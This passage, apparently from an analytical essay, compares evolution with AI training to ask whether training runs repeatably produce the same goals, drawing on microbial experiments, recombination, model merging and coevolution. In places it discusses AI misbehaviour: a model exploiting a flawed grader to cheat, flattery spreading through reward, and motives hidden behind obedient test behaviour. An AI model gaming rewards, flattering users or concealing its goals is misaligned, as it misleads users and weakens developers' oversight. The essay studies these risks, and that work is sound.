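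A single model has no rare variants that could replace it. If it learns an easy shortcut early, training has to correct it by changing the same parameters. That may be easier than it sounds, since further training can often undo a habit, whereas bacteria can't rebuild a deleted gene.

The antibiotic experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of population size from that of dose, because large populations adapted faster and so faced higher doses. Schenk and colleagues found no effect of dose on the types of mutation among populations of the same size, which suggests that the supply of mutations was the main cause. They also note that earlier experiments differed on whether repeatability was greatest in large, intermediate or small populations, and they cite *Mutation supply and the repeatability of selection for antibiotic resistance* (2017) as an example for intermediate ones.

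Adaptation may depend less on population size in sexual animals with plenty of stored genetic variation. In *Population bottleneck has only marginal effect on fitness evolution and its repeatability*, Bisschop, Blankers and colleagues (2022) bred nematode worms from five founding females, from 50, or from a large and varied population. They then started every population with 500 worms per plate, fed it an unfamiliar, poor food for 15 weeks (about 21 generations), and measured how fast it grew. Chance accounted for a larger share of the variation in the populations founded by five females, but neither average fitness nor its variance among replicates differed significantly between the three groups.

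With five replicates per treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. A test for greater variance after the tightest bottleneck alone gave a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual cutoff. Still, the result fits the fruit flies that re-evolved old life schedules from variants they already had. Worms from even a few founders may have carried enough useful variants to adapt without new mutations.

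Post-training has something similar to stored variation. One pretrained model can produce many answers to the same prompt, and reinforcement learning makes some of them more common. Runs that start from that model have the same initial range of behaviours, so they may respond as consistently as the flies did, at least where the rewarded behaviour was already fairly common.

### Where a population can go both ways

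A saddle point is a place in the loss landscape that is flat at its centre, with the loss rising in some directions and falling in others. A simple one is

L = (x² − y²)/2

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 shrinks x and multiplies y by 1.1 at every step. Two models that start at y = 0.001 and y = −0.001 are almost identical, but after 73 steps one is near +1 and the other near −1. If the landscape beyond has a separate valley on each side, the models will stay apart. Networks that Kwok's team copied early in training also stayed apart after tiny changes.

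A population spread across the saddle could go down both sides. In an online discussion of the equivalence between mutation and gradient descent, one critic argued that a population on a neural network's loss landscape would soon divide into many branches, and so resemble many training runs rather than one. A defender of the equivalence replied that genes in his model eventually mix through the whole population, which rules out a lasting split. He accepted that real species sometimes split but thought this had little to do with the analogy.

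The fact that evolution acts on a population matters quite a lot for repeatability. Whether a split between two types lasts depends on the population. If two equally fit asexual types compete for the same food, drift eventually removes one. Starting from equal numbers, this takes about 1.4N generations on average, where N is the population size. For a million bacteria, that is 1.4 million generations, more than 20 times as long as Lenski's experiment had run by 2018. If one type were just 0.1 percent fitter, it would take over in about 14,000 generations.

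Two types that live on different foods can both survive indefinitely. *The Repeatability of Adaptive Radiation During Long-Term Experimental Evolution of Escherichia coli* (Saxer, Doebeli and Travisano, 2010) describes how competition for resources can divide a species into specialists. This seems to be why one of Lenski's flasks has contained two types since before generation 6,000.

Suppose 12 large populations each divide evenly at a saddle between two valleys. An experimenter who compares them will find 12 similar mixtures and conclude that evolution repeats itself. A model can't divide this way because it has only one set of parameters, although it can behave differently on different inputs, which is a little like coexistence. If 12 models pass the same saddle and each is equally likely to enter either valley, independently of the others, the chance that they all enter the same one is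 one in 2,048.

### When developers train several models

A developer can bring back a small population by training several models, or saving many checkpoints from one run, and releasing the best. Suppose one run in five produces goal B, the rest produce goal A, and models with goal B score slightly higher on whatever the developer measures. The chance of releasing a model with goal B after k runs is

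1 − 0.8^k

Suppose a developer trains several models independently and keeps the one with the highest score. If each run has a 20 percent chance of producing the higher-scoring of two goals, the chance that the kept model has that goal is 20 percent with one run, 49 percent with three and 89 percent with ten. The result is therefore less predictable with three runs than with one or ten. If both goals earn the same score, the chance stays at 20 percent however many models the developer trains.

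The developer might instead test for the bad goal directly and retrain until a model passes. Suppose the test catches nine out of ten bad models and never fails a good one. If half of all runs are bad, a model that passes has a 9 percent chance of being bad, down from 50 percent. But if every run produces the bad goal, the developer will need about ten runs to get a pass, and the model that passes will still be bad. Selection among runs works only if the runs differ, so variable training is better for this method than perfectly repeatable training.

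Checkpoints from one run vary less than separate runs do, because they share a history. If the model's goal was settled early, choosing among later checkpoints can't change it. Even ten separate runs are a tiny population by biological standards. If an outcome occurs once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 99 percent chance that none of the ten will show it. The closest match to natural selection is population-based training, which trains several models at once and repeatedly replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones.

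### Averages hide variation

Most replay experiments measure a whole culture, as Lachapelle's and Bisschop's teams did, which averages out the differences among its members. A training run produces a single model, so its result is not averaged in this way. By itself, this contrast means that evidence from large populations understates how much training runs vary. Schenk and colleagues sequenced one random clone from each population, which is closer to comparing one model with another.

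Small asexual populations can mislead in the opposite direction, because they often differ only in which mutation arrived first. Pretraining doesn't wait for mutations. The understatement is probably largest early in pretraining, when runs diverge most easily, and smaller for post-training runs that all start from the same pretrained model.

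## Does it matter that organisms recombine their genes?

Sex can bring useful mutations that arose in different individuals together in one descendant, so they no longer have to compete. Gradient descent gets the same benefit by making every helpful change to the same model. But sex also puts each gene variant into many genetic combinations, and training has only weak substitutes for that, so the parts of a finished model may work only with each other. In this respect, asexual microbes are a better guide to AI than sexual animals are.

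### Joining and separating mutations

Suppose 10 percent of a population carries useful mutation A when useful mutation B arises in one individual. That individual has a 90 percent chance of lacking A. Without sex, the lineages carrying A and B then usually compete with each other, which is called clonal interference. If the organisms reproduce sexually, carriers of A and B can mate and leave descendants with both mutations.

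Recombination also separates useful mutations from harmful ones. If a mutation that raises fitness by 5 percent arises in a cell with an older one that lowers it by 2 percent, an asexual lineage gains about 3 percent, and the harmful mutation spreads along with the useful one. Biologists call this genetic hitchhiking. In a sexual population, some descendants inherit only the useful mutation and reproduce faster than the rest.

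Researchers observed both effects in baker's yeast, which can reproduce with or without sex. They started six sexual and 12 asexual populations, each from a single clone, kept each at an effective size of about 100,000 cells, and made the sexual ones mate every 90 generations. After about 1,000 generations, the sexual populations had adapted significantly faster than the asexual ones.

The team then sequenced four populations of each kind. In the asexual populations, 143 of the 183 mutations detected (78 percent) had taken over, compared with only 27 of 167 (16 percent) in the sexual ones. Mutations that leave a gene's protein unchanged usually have little effect, yet 20 of 27 took over in the asexual populations, compared with none of 22 in the sexual ones. Some of the mutations that took over in the asexual populations were measurably harmful. One mutation that took over in a sexual population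 also looked harmful when the team put it into the ancestor, but it was useful alongside the mutations that had evolved with it.

Hitchhiking adds chance to evolution, because the mutations that spread with a useful one depend on which cell it happened to arise in. Hitchhikers that make no difference in the flask could still matter in other environments.

### Is evolution more repeatable with sex?

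One would therefore expect sexual populations to evolve more alike. Lachapelle and Colegrave (2017), in *The effect of sex on the repeatability of evolution in different environments*, tested this on the same species of alga that Lachapelle's team had used to study population size. They crossed three pairs of wild strains to get three ancestries. In each of four environments, they kept six sexual and six asexual lines from each ancestry, 144 lines in all. Each line started with eight genotypes and evolved for about 300 generations, during which the sexual lines mated six times. The researchers then measured how much the variation in growth rate had changed. Compared with asexual reproduction, sex had these effects:

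| Environment | Adaptation | Differences between ancestries | Differences between replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium sulphate | Faster | Smaller | Larger |
| Table salt | Faster | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Two herbicides | No clear effect | Larger | Smaller |
| Ordinary growth medium | No clear effect | No clear effect | Larger |

In sodium sulphate, sex made evolution less dependent on ancestry but also less predictable among populations that started out identical. With herbicides, both effects reversed. Some of the smaller differences may not be real, because the researchers measured ancestors and descendants in separate tests. Seven sexual lines also died out after failing to mate.

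Theory allows both results. Suppose two mutations are harmful alone but beneficial together. If the harm is slight, carriers of each mutation persist, and mating brings the two together, so more populations acquire the beneficial combination. If the harm is severe, carriers are rare, and mating mostly breaks up any double mutant that arises. Lachapelle and Colegrave didn't know enough about the genetics of their four environments to say which case applied.

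Kosheleva and Desai, in *Recombination alters the dynamics of adaptation on standing variation*, got a clearer result. They crossed two very different laboratory strains of yeast and founded 72 populations, each with its own set of at least 100,000 genotypes. A third of the populations never mated, a third mated every 120 generations and a third every 40. In the asexual populations, one clone soon took over, adaptation stalled, and replicates varied widely. Even a modest amount of sex made evolution more deterministic, and the sexual populations were still adapting after 960 generations. (Six of the 12 asexual populations with single sets of chromosomes doubled their genomes, and the main analysis left these out.)

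The number of founding genotypes may explain why the two experiments disagree. Asexual algal populations of the same ancestry all began with the same eight genotypes, so the same genotype could take over each time. The asexual yeast populations each began with a different collection of genotypes, so different ones took over. Sexual yeast populations could keep making new combinations from variants that all the populations shared.

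Other work also finds that yeast populations with plenty of inherited variation adapt in repeatable ways. Linder, Zabanavar and colleagues (2022) report this in *Adaptation in Outbred Sexual Yeast is Repeatable, Polygenic and Favors Rare Haplotypes*, and *Embracing Complexity*, a 2023 review, concludes that such populations often adapt in parallel. Sex therefore seems to make evolution more repeatable when populations share a large stock of variants, but not in general.

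### Variants that work in many combinations

An obvious disadvantage of sex is that it breaks up the best combinations of genes as well as the worst, since a very fit parent passes on only half its genes. Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008) argued that this is part of why sex is useful. Livnat and Papadimitriou write in *Sex as an Algorithm* (2016) that asexual evolution favours the best single combination, whereas sexual evolution favours "mixable" variants, which do reasonably well in many combinations.

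Simons Foundation's *Why Sex?* (2010) illustrates the idea with two genes, A and B, that each have three variants. The numbers give the fitness of each combination:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| B2 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| B3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

A1 is excellent with B1 and terrible with B2, and averages 4. A3 is never the best match for B1 or B2, but it averages about 4.7. Suppose all nine combinations start equally common. Without sex, A1B1 and A2B2 each make up about 45 percent of the population after ten generations, and A3B3 makes up about 10 percent. If mating completely reshuffles the genes every generation, A3 and B3 each reach about 85 percent.

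The starting point can still decide the outcome. If A1 and B1 each start at 40 percent and the other variants at 30 percent, A1 occurs with B1 often enough that the pair eventually takes over despite recombination. A variant's success depends on how well it works with the partners that are common at the time, so even complete mixing doesn't guarantee that two populations with slightly different histories will converge.

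When organisms recombine their genes, selection among existing combinations provides information about combinations that don't exist yet. Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020), in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, simulated one generation of 2,000 individuals with 16 genes. With two variants of each gene, there were 65,536 possible combinations, and only about 4 percent of them occurred. When one variant was about 1 percent better than its alternative across all the combinations, it became more common in 58 percent of trials. When it was at least 8 percent better and there was no genetic drift, it became more common in 98 to 100 percent. Like randomisation in a trial, sex produces an unbiased sample of combinations for selection to act on, though only of variants that already exist.

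It is less clear how much this explains about real organisms. Sean Rice, an evolutionary biologist quoted by the Simons Foundation, thought sex might also help by producing new combinations faster than mutation does, and that the two benefits would be hard to separate. The theory also doesn't explain how sex survives in the short term, when it seems to raise fitness more slowly.

### What does this work in training?

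Clonal interference has no counterpart within a single pretraining run, and hitchhiking is mostly absent too. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to its own slope, so a harmful change doesn't spread just because it occurs alongside a useful one, although changing one output can shift others that depend on the same parameters. Reinforcement learning comes closer to hitchhiking. In the simplest version of GRPO, a whole answer gets one score. If a correct answer contains a flattering remark, the update makes the remark more likely too, even though it didn't help make the answer correct.

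The reward a flattering remark gets from appearing in a correct answer tends to cancel out over many answers, because the remark also appears in wrong ones. Varied answers therefore partly serve the purpose of recombination, by pairing the same habit with different reasoning. But if a model nearly always flatters the user when it solves a problem, training can't use the score to separate flattery from problem-solving. Which habits are rewarded only because they accompany useful ones could differ from run to run.

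Developers can also force the parts of a model to work in different combinations. Vasylenko and colleagues credit the mixability theory with helping to inspire an advance behind the success of deep learning in 2012. This appears to be dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step so that no part can rely on particular others being present. But developers often pretrain large language models without dropout. It also only combines parts of the same model, so it doesn't test whether they would work with parts from another training run.

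A network with two parameters shows why they might not. Let its output be uv times its input, and let the correct output equal the input. The loss is

L = (uv − 1)²/2

Gradient descent from (0.1, 0.1) reaches u = v = 1, and from (−0.1, −0.1) it reaches u = v = −1. Both networks have zero loss and behave identically. But each parameter is useful only with the one it was trained with, so taking u from one network and v from the other gives an output with the wrong sign and a loss of 2. Averaging the networks gives u = v = 0, with a loss of 0.5.

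### Averaging and merging models

The closest thing to sex between AI models is merging, which combines the parameters of two or more trained models. The simplest method averages them. Researchers judge whether this will work by following the straight line between models A and B and measuring the loss barrier, the largest value for t between 0 and 1 of

L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − [(1 − t)L(θ_A) + tL(θ_B)]

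A barrier near zero means that every mixture performs about as well as the two originals. In the example above, the barrier is 0.5.

If two models branch off from the same partly trained model, a straight line of low loss almost always connects them, according to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025). Kwok's experiments with altered copies showed that the branching mustn't happen too early. Models trained from separate random starts usually can't be averaged directly, though a curved path of low loss often connects them.

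Part of the reason is that a network's units have no fixed order. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orders, and nothing makes separate runs arrive at the same one. Averaging then blends units that do different jobs. Git Re-Basin, a method described in *Model Merging* (2026), reorders the units of one model to match the other before averaging. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes a 2022 conjecture that, after suitable reordering, independently trained solutions all lie in a single, roughly bowl-shaped region of low loss.

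If the conjecture is right, many solutions that look different are the same solution with its parts in a different order. Researchers have extended realignment to large architectures and to more than two models, but it doesn't always work. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) notes that signals inside an averaged network can lose much of their variation even after alignment. For example, averaging two unrelated signals that each have a variance of 1 gives a signal with a variance of 0.5. *Model Merging* reports that barriers can remain even after good alignment.

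The main problem in merging models fine-tuned from one pretrained model is interference, where one task requires raising a parameter and another requires lowering it. Aligning the models' parameters is rarely difficult. Averaging can also remove peculiarities. If one run in ten develops an odd habit, averaging all ten models shrinks the parameter changes behind it to a tenth of their size. This will often weaken the habit, though not necessarily in proportion. A developer who merges several runs may therefore get a more repeatable result than one who releases a single run.

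Merging models is still a poor match for sexual recombination. Offspring inherit whole gene variants, while averaging models blends their parameters, which is more like the blending inheritance that many biologists assumed before they knew of Mendel's work. Developers also usually merge models once, after training, whereas sexual populations recombine their genes every generation, so selection can gradually remove variants that work badly with others.

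The height of the barrier is also weak evidence about whether two models share goals. Models with different goals can score equally well, and the two networks in the example behaved identically despite the high barrier between them. Tests that transform the input are more informative. Researchers have used them to study whether connected models rely on the same features, as in Hubinger's example of the swapped colours.

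### Which lessons carry over?

Recombination can change how alike separate populations become, so it may matter to whether separate training runs end up with the same goals. It is reasonable to set recombination aside when asking only whether a system's goals end up matching what selection rewarded, because natural selection and training both favour whatever scores well.

Prairie voles, dogs and humans evolved in populations that kept recombining a shared stock of genetic variants. A variant that supported attachment to a mate had to work in many different brains before it could become common. Separately pretrained models share no such stock, and a feature that produces a goal in one model has only had to work in that model. If recombination is part of why animal populations respond similarly to selection, ignoring it will lead people to overestimate how similar the goals of separately pretrained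 models are. The error should be smaller for post-training runs that start from the same pretrained model, because they start with the same features.

Comparisons with asexual microbes need less correction, because their mutations, like updates to a model, have to work only within one lineage. Anyone using these microbes to forecast pretraining still has to discount their clonal interference and hitchhiking. Hitchhiking is worth keeping in the comparison for reinforcement learning, where a habit can spread merely because it accompanied a success.

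## Does it matter that environments shift and rivals coevolve?

Lenski's microbes got the same fresh broth every day, but most organisms live in conditions that change, often because of what they or their rivals do. This can make an outcome depend heavily on the order of events, although some arms races end the same way every time. Pretraining has little of this contingency because developers choose the text in advance. Reinforcement learning and the decisions around it have much more, so anyone who assumes that training data never depend on what the model does will overestimate how repeatable AI goals are.

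### Shocks, feedback and rivals

An outside shock, such as a drought, happens regardless of what the population does. Blount and colleagues include rare disturbances like this, and the order of mutations, among the chance events that can affect how a lineage evolves. But a shock makes two populations differ only if it affects them differently or they are already in different states when it happens. If every replicate population goes through the same drought in the same generation, they may all adapt to it in the same way.

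Organisms also change their own surroundings. Beavers flood valleys, and in Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, some bacteria leaked acetate that others evolved to eat. A chance mutation can therefore alter the surroundings in ways that favour some later mutations over others. This feedback helped one population evolve the ability to grow on citrate, although citrate had been present throughout, according to the experiment's website, The LTEE.

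Rivals evolve in response to each other. When a virus gets better at infecting bacteria, the bacteria that resist it survive more often, and their spread then favours a different kind of virus. A mutation that was harmful to the virus may be useful a week later.

### A virus that needed its host to evolve

Justin Meyer and colleagues studied such an arms race between the virus lambda and the bacterium *E. coli* in *Repeatability and contingency in the evolution of a key innovation* (2012). Lambda normally enters the cell by attaching to a surface protein, LamB. In about a quarter of the populations where the two evolved together, lambda gained the ability to use a second protein, OmpF, which took four mutations in the gene for the part of the virus that attaches to the cell. This happened only after the bacteria had evolved to make less LamB, and certain other mutations in the bacteria prevented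 it entirely.

In *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* (2022), Gupta, Zaman and colleagues built viruses with different combinations of ten mutations and measured how well 580 of them did against the original bacteria and 131 against resistant ones. The virus's fitness landscape had a different shape on each host. In one population they reconstructed from frozen samples, the virus's first mutation helped only against the original bacteria, and the next helped only against resistant ones. Resistance gave the bacteria no clear advantage until the virus had begun to improve. So the virus changed first, although it had looked as though the bacteria did. The bacteria then evolved resistance, and only after that did a new way of entering the cell become advantageous to the virus.

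The team also reran the experiment from different starting points:

| Virus at the start | Bacteria at the start | Populations that evolved the new way in |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3 of 12 |
| Original | Already resistant | 0 of 12 |
| One or two mutations short | Already resistant | 16 of 24 |

The contrast between three successes and zero is weak evidence by itself. If the starting bacteria made no difference, all three successes would still fall in the first group about 11 percent of the time. But at the earlier experiment's success rate of one in four, 12 failures in a row would happen only about 3 percent of the time. Resistant bacteria block the innovation if the virus meets them too early, but the bottom row shows that they don't block it once the virus has made some progress.

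Gupta and colleagues argue that coevolution makes this innovation repeatable, because each side's response prepares the next step in the right order. "Repeatable" seems too strong a word for something that happens a quarter of the time. The probability that two such populations have the same outcome is 0.25² + 0.75², or 62.5 percent, which is not much higher than the 50 percent for two coin tosses.

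Other arms races are much more regular. In *The Molecular and Genetic Basis of Repeatable Coevolution*, Perry, Barrick and Bohannan (2015) kept *E. coli* with a different virus, T3, in seven separate vessels for 30 days. In all seven, the bacteria evolved resistance, a new type of virus evolved that could infect both resistant and original cells, and the bacteria then evolved further resistance. So we can't predict whether evolution will be repeatable just from the presence of a rival. It probably depends on whether each adaptation leaves the other side with one good way to respond or several.

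### Changing the target

Researchers can also change the conditions on purpose. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel grid. For some networks, the task was always to detect whether both halves contained a target pattern. For others, the task kept alternating between detecting whether both halves contained one and whether either half did.

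The networks became tangled when the question was fixed and modular when it alternated. In the modular networks, a separate cluster of units handled each half of the question and a small final part combined the two answers, so only that final part had to change when the question did. According to *Facilitated Variation*, genomes that evolve under such changing goals carry information about past goals, and a small mutation can then produce a large and useful change in behaviour. This prepares a population for new goals only if those goals resemble the old ones.

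Later researchers found this effect fragile, so a history of changing targets may not reliably affect how a system responds to the next one. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network. An informal attempt to reproduce the neural-network experiment, with simpler rules for choosing parents, produced tangled networks whether or not the target changed.

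Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018), in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, had similar trouble with a different model, in which a network of genes must produce one pattern of activity and later a second pattern as well. Adding the second pattern made the networks less modular at first, and more modular only after the researchers changed how the algorithm chose which networks would reproduce.

A changing goal isn't necessary for modularity either. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks on the eight-pixel task for 25,000 generations with a fixed goal, and in some trials they also selected for fewer and shorter connections. The left and right halves ended up in separate modules in 56 percent of trials with this added selection and in none without it. The added selection produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their most effective,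 and more than slowly changing goals did.

Clune and colleagues then took networks that answered the "both" question perfectly and switched them to "either". Those that had evolved with the connection cost typically needed 3 generations to adapt and the others needed 65, even though all had scored equally on the first question. Structure also varied among networks evolved under the same conditions, since 44 percent of the trials with the cost failed to separate left from right.

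There is less evidence about gradient descent. In an informal test, an experimenter trained networks to do arithmetic on pairs of handwritten digits and found that varying the sum changed a rough measure of modularity by about 20 percent. The test included only about four runs of each kind, and the experimenter didn't fully trust the measure.

### Do training data respond to the model?

People often dismiss these comparisons because training data are fixed. This is nearly true of pretraining, where the text doesn't depend on what the model does. Earlier models do influence later ones, because the web now contains a lot of text that earlier models wrote and a lot of discussion of how they behave, but this doesn't make two runs on the same text differ. A pretraining run is therefore less sensitive to the timing of events than lambda's evolution was.

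In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, chance affects whether a run ever discovers a rare behaviour. It also affects common behaviours, because feedback can magnify small differences in them. Suppose a developer trains a model on a collection of its own answers, some blunt and some tactful, and the model learns to give blunt answers in the same proportion as the collection. Each new answer joins the collection, and the model trains again. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn.

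If the collection starts with one answer of each kind, the final share of blunt answers is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. In one run in five, more than 90 percent of the answers end up being of one kind, although nothing in the process favours either. If the collection starts with 100 answers of each kind, about 95 percent of runs end between 43 and 57 percent blunt. Starting with many examples therefore makes the outcome much more repeatable.

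Rewards can have the same effect. If tactful answers consistently score higher and so enter the collection more often, they eventually dominate in every run. With this kind of feedback, runs should differ most in habits that the reward barely affects. Those habits could include parts of a model's goal that nobody thought to test.

Some training also involves rivals. In self-play, a model practises against copies of itself. In adversarial training, one model looks for prompts that make another misbehave, and developers then train the second to handle them better. Each model adapts to what the other has already learned, as the virus and the bacteria adapt to each other.

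Developers respond to models as well. Suppose half of all runs of a training recipe produce a model that flatters users, and the other half produce one that pads its answers. Each developer then changes the reward to penalise whichever fault appears. Two laboratories that start with the same recipe will end up with different rewards half the time, and the chance outcome of an early run will affect every later model.

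The timing of such a correction may matter too. A developer who repairs a flaw in a grading program after a model has exploited it is roughly like the bacteria that evolved resistance. A model trained with the repaired grader from the start may never learn to cheat, while one that has already learned an easy trick may need only a small further change to learn a harder one. The evolution of a virus is weak evidence about this, but developers could test it cheaply by making the same repair early in some training runs and late in others.

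### Why the order of training matters

Even if every piece of data is fixed, the order can affect the result. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the loss on two data sources, A and B, at the starting parameters θ₀. One step of gradient descent on A moves the parameters by −ηg_A. The model then takes its step on B from a slightly different place, where B's loss has a slightly different slope. The Hessian, H_B, is the table of rates at which that slope changes as each parameter moves, so the new slope is about g_B − ηH_B g_A. After both steps, the parameters are

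θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

Training on B first gives the same expression with H_A g_B at the end. Subtracting one from the other leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Mathematicians say that two operations commute if their order makes no difference. These updates don't commute unless the two products happen to be equal.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0. Source A pulls θ towards +1, with a loss of (θ − 1)²/2, and source B pulls it towards −1, with a loss of (θ + 1)²/2. With a step size of 0.1, a step on A moves θ to 0.1, and a step on B then moves it to −0.01. In the opposite order, θ ends at +0.01. The first result minus the second is −0.02, which matches the formula.

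Order makes a much larger difference when the stages are longer. Training for a hundred steps on A and then a hundred on B leaves the parameter practically at −1, and the reverse order leaves it practically at +1. Alternating single steps keeps it within 0.1 of zero. Order should therefore matter less in pretraining, which usually mixes its sources, than in post-training, where developers often finish one kind of training before starting the next.

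Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, tested the formula on four language models with between one and eight billion parameters. Each model took one small training step on each of two sources, such as computer code and legal text, in both orders, starting from the same point each time. Given the starting model, the two sources and both finished models, the formula correctly identified which order produced which model in 66 of 72 cases (92 percent). Guessing would be right half the time.

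This was much easier with both finished models to compare. With only one, the method was right 78 percent of the time for one of the four language models and no better than chance for the other three, so it wouldn't let anyone infer a training history from a single released model.

The trace also faded quickly. In a further test on the four-billion-parameter model, Sweeney gave both versions up to 16 more updates on the same text from a third source. In 18 of 20 runs, the two versions initially differed in the direction the formula predicted. Among those 18, the median share of the difference that remained in that direction was 27 percent after four updates, 14 percent after eight and 7 percent after 16. In some runs, the difference reversed sign. This doesn't prove that the two versions became alike, because they could have drifted apart in other directions.

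These experiments used plain gradient descent with very small steps. Most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. The formula for plain gradient descent does little better than chance at predicting which data order works best with AdamW. Order may matter more with such optimisers, because swapping the data then changes the parameters in proportion to the step size η rather than η², which is a thousand times smaller when η is 0.001.

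The consequences for goals are also indirect, because Sweeney measured how well models predicted text, not what they valued. Beatty's distinction between two senses of contingency is still useful. The order of the main stages is part of the recipe, so it can make one company's models differ from another's without making either company's runs unpredictable. The order of examples within a stage usually depends on the random seed, so it can also make runs of the same recipe differ.

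### Two networks that draw the same skull

A model's history may also affect how it is organised inside, even when its behaviour doesn't reveal that history. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they found interesting as parents for the next generation. They had no fixed goal, so if a mutation made an egg look like a teapot, they could start breeding teapots. The researchers then trained a second network of equivalent shape, starting from random parameters, to copy the finished skull by gradient descent, and the two pictures looked identical.

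The networks were very different inside. The bred one used the same parts for both sides of the face, and changing a single parameter could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained one built the two sides separately, and changing its parameters only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation, because it handles one idea in several disconnected places while ideas that should be separate interfere with one another.

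The picture covers every possible input, so these networks cannot behave differently off-distribution. But they would respond differently to further changes, as Clune's modular and tangled networks did. If pretrained models can differ in this way, two that score equally well may react differently to the same post-training.

The comparison doesn't show that evolution organises networks better than gradient descent does, because the two networks differed in several other ways:

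- People chose the bred pictures, and may have favoured lineages that varied in ways that made sense to them.
- The bred network grew from a smaller one, while the trained network had its full size from the start.
- Gradient descent had to copy a finished picture, while the bred network reached the skull through a long series of other pictures.

Kumar and colleagues expect that evolution towards a single fixed target would also produce fractured networks, and that gradient descent might avoid them if researchers used it in a more open-ended way. One way to test the second idea would be to train a network by gradient descent on the series of pictures that led to the skull, growing the network along the way.

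Their evidence about language models is thinner. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such signs become subtler or disappear in larger models, but point out that, as the skull shows, a network can behave well and still be disorganised inside.

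### Is training more like breeding?

Picbreeder's visitors were selective breeders, and some critics of the evolutionary analogy think AI developers are too, because they choose a model's training text and reward. Developers have finer control, since they can adjust a model after every batch, while a dog breeder has to wait for suitable puppies.

In *The selfish machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich respond to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection among AI systems would favour selfish ones. The philosophers reply that selection becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent planners direct it. People can select AI systems for docility and obedience, so even ruthless competition between companies need not favour selfishness. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went feral, competing and reproducing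 without human supervision.

Breeders also get traits they did not select. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces also gave them trouble breathing. In a Soviet experiment, researchers bred foxes for tameness, and some of the foxes developed floppy ears and patchy coats. However, the foxes' ancestors came from fur farms, and some of these traits may predate the experiment.

The objection doesn't depend on the foxes. Lande's equation shows how selection on one trait can change another, and developers face the same problem when a reward for one behaviour also changes how a model responds to a different prompt. Breeders and developers can select only for what they can observe. If users rate flattering answers highly, a reward based on their ratings will favour flattery, even if the developer wanted honesty.

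Boudry and Friederich could fairly answer that a breeder who notices an unwanted trait can select against it. This works for a bad temper or a weak heart, but less well for a motive, because different motives can produce the same obedient behaviour in every test. Breeding is therefore good evidence that deliberate selection can produce the behaviour people ask for, but much weaker evidence that it produces the goal they had in mind.

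Breeding also suggests that some traits will be more repeatable than others. Breeders produced tameness in more than one species, so they would probably get it again if they started over. The side effects would depend more on the founding animals and on which faults the breeders happened to notice. Similarly, two laboratories that select for helpfulness may both get helpful models whose goals differ in ways that neither laboratory tested. If the repeated success of domestication is a guide to AI, separately developed models should resemble each other mainly in traits that developers can observe and consistently reward.

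## Does it matter that genes shape behaviour only indirectly?

Breeders choose animals for their behaviour, but the animals pass on genes, which have to build a brain that then learns. Gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that produce a model's behaviour. This difference probably has more effect on which goals appear than on whether the same goals would appear if the process were run again. Evolution and training both tend to find simple outcomes, which makes their results more repeatable. But a motive that takes few genes to build may not be the one a network learns most easily.

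### Why random mutations favour simple shapes

The genotype-phenotype map is the process, including development, by which genes produce bodies and behaviour. Many genotypes lead to the same result, and some results come from vastly more genotypes than others.

Suppose a monkey types at random on a keyboard with M keys. Its chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 characters is 1/M^1000. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, the monkey can produce a particular string of 1,000 digits by typing just the 21 characters *print "01" 500 times;* and its chance of doing that is 1/M^21. A random program is therefore far more likely to produce a particular patterned string than a particular patternless one of the same length.

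Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that mutation resembles the typing and development resembles the computer. A symmetric structure repeats its parts, so it needs fewer instructions, more genotypes produce it, and mutations hit on it more often. They expect the probability that a random genotype produces phenotype p to obey

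P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

where K(p) is roughly the length of the shortest description of p, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the upper limit.

They tested this in simulations where square tiles stick together, as proteins do when they assemble into clusters. All 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes were equally fit, yet the 17 most symmetric ones accounted for about 30 percent of outcomes. Two runs would therefore end with the same shape at least 0.5 percent of the time (0.3²/17), about 70,000 times as often as if every shape were equally likely. Exact matches are still rare, so the bias makes the general type of outcome much more predictable than the exact shape.

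Real molecules show a similar pattern. RNA molecules 30 letters long can fold into about three million shapes, but a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603 of them. The most common shapes in nature were mostly those that random sequences produce most often. Selection still plays a part, but it can't favour a slightly better shape that never arises. The deletions in antibiotic-treated bacteria likewise spread ahead of more useful changes because they happened so often.

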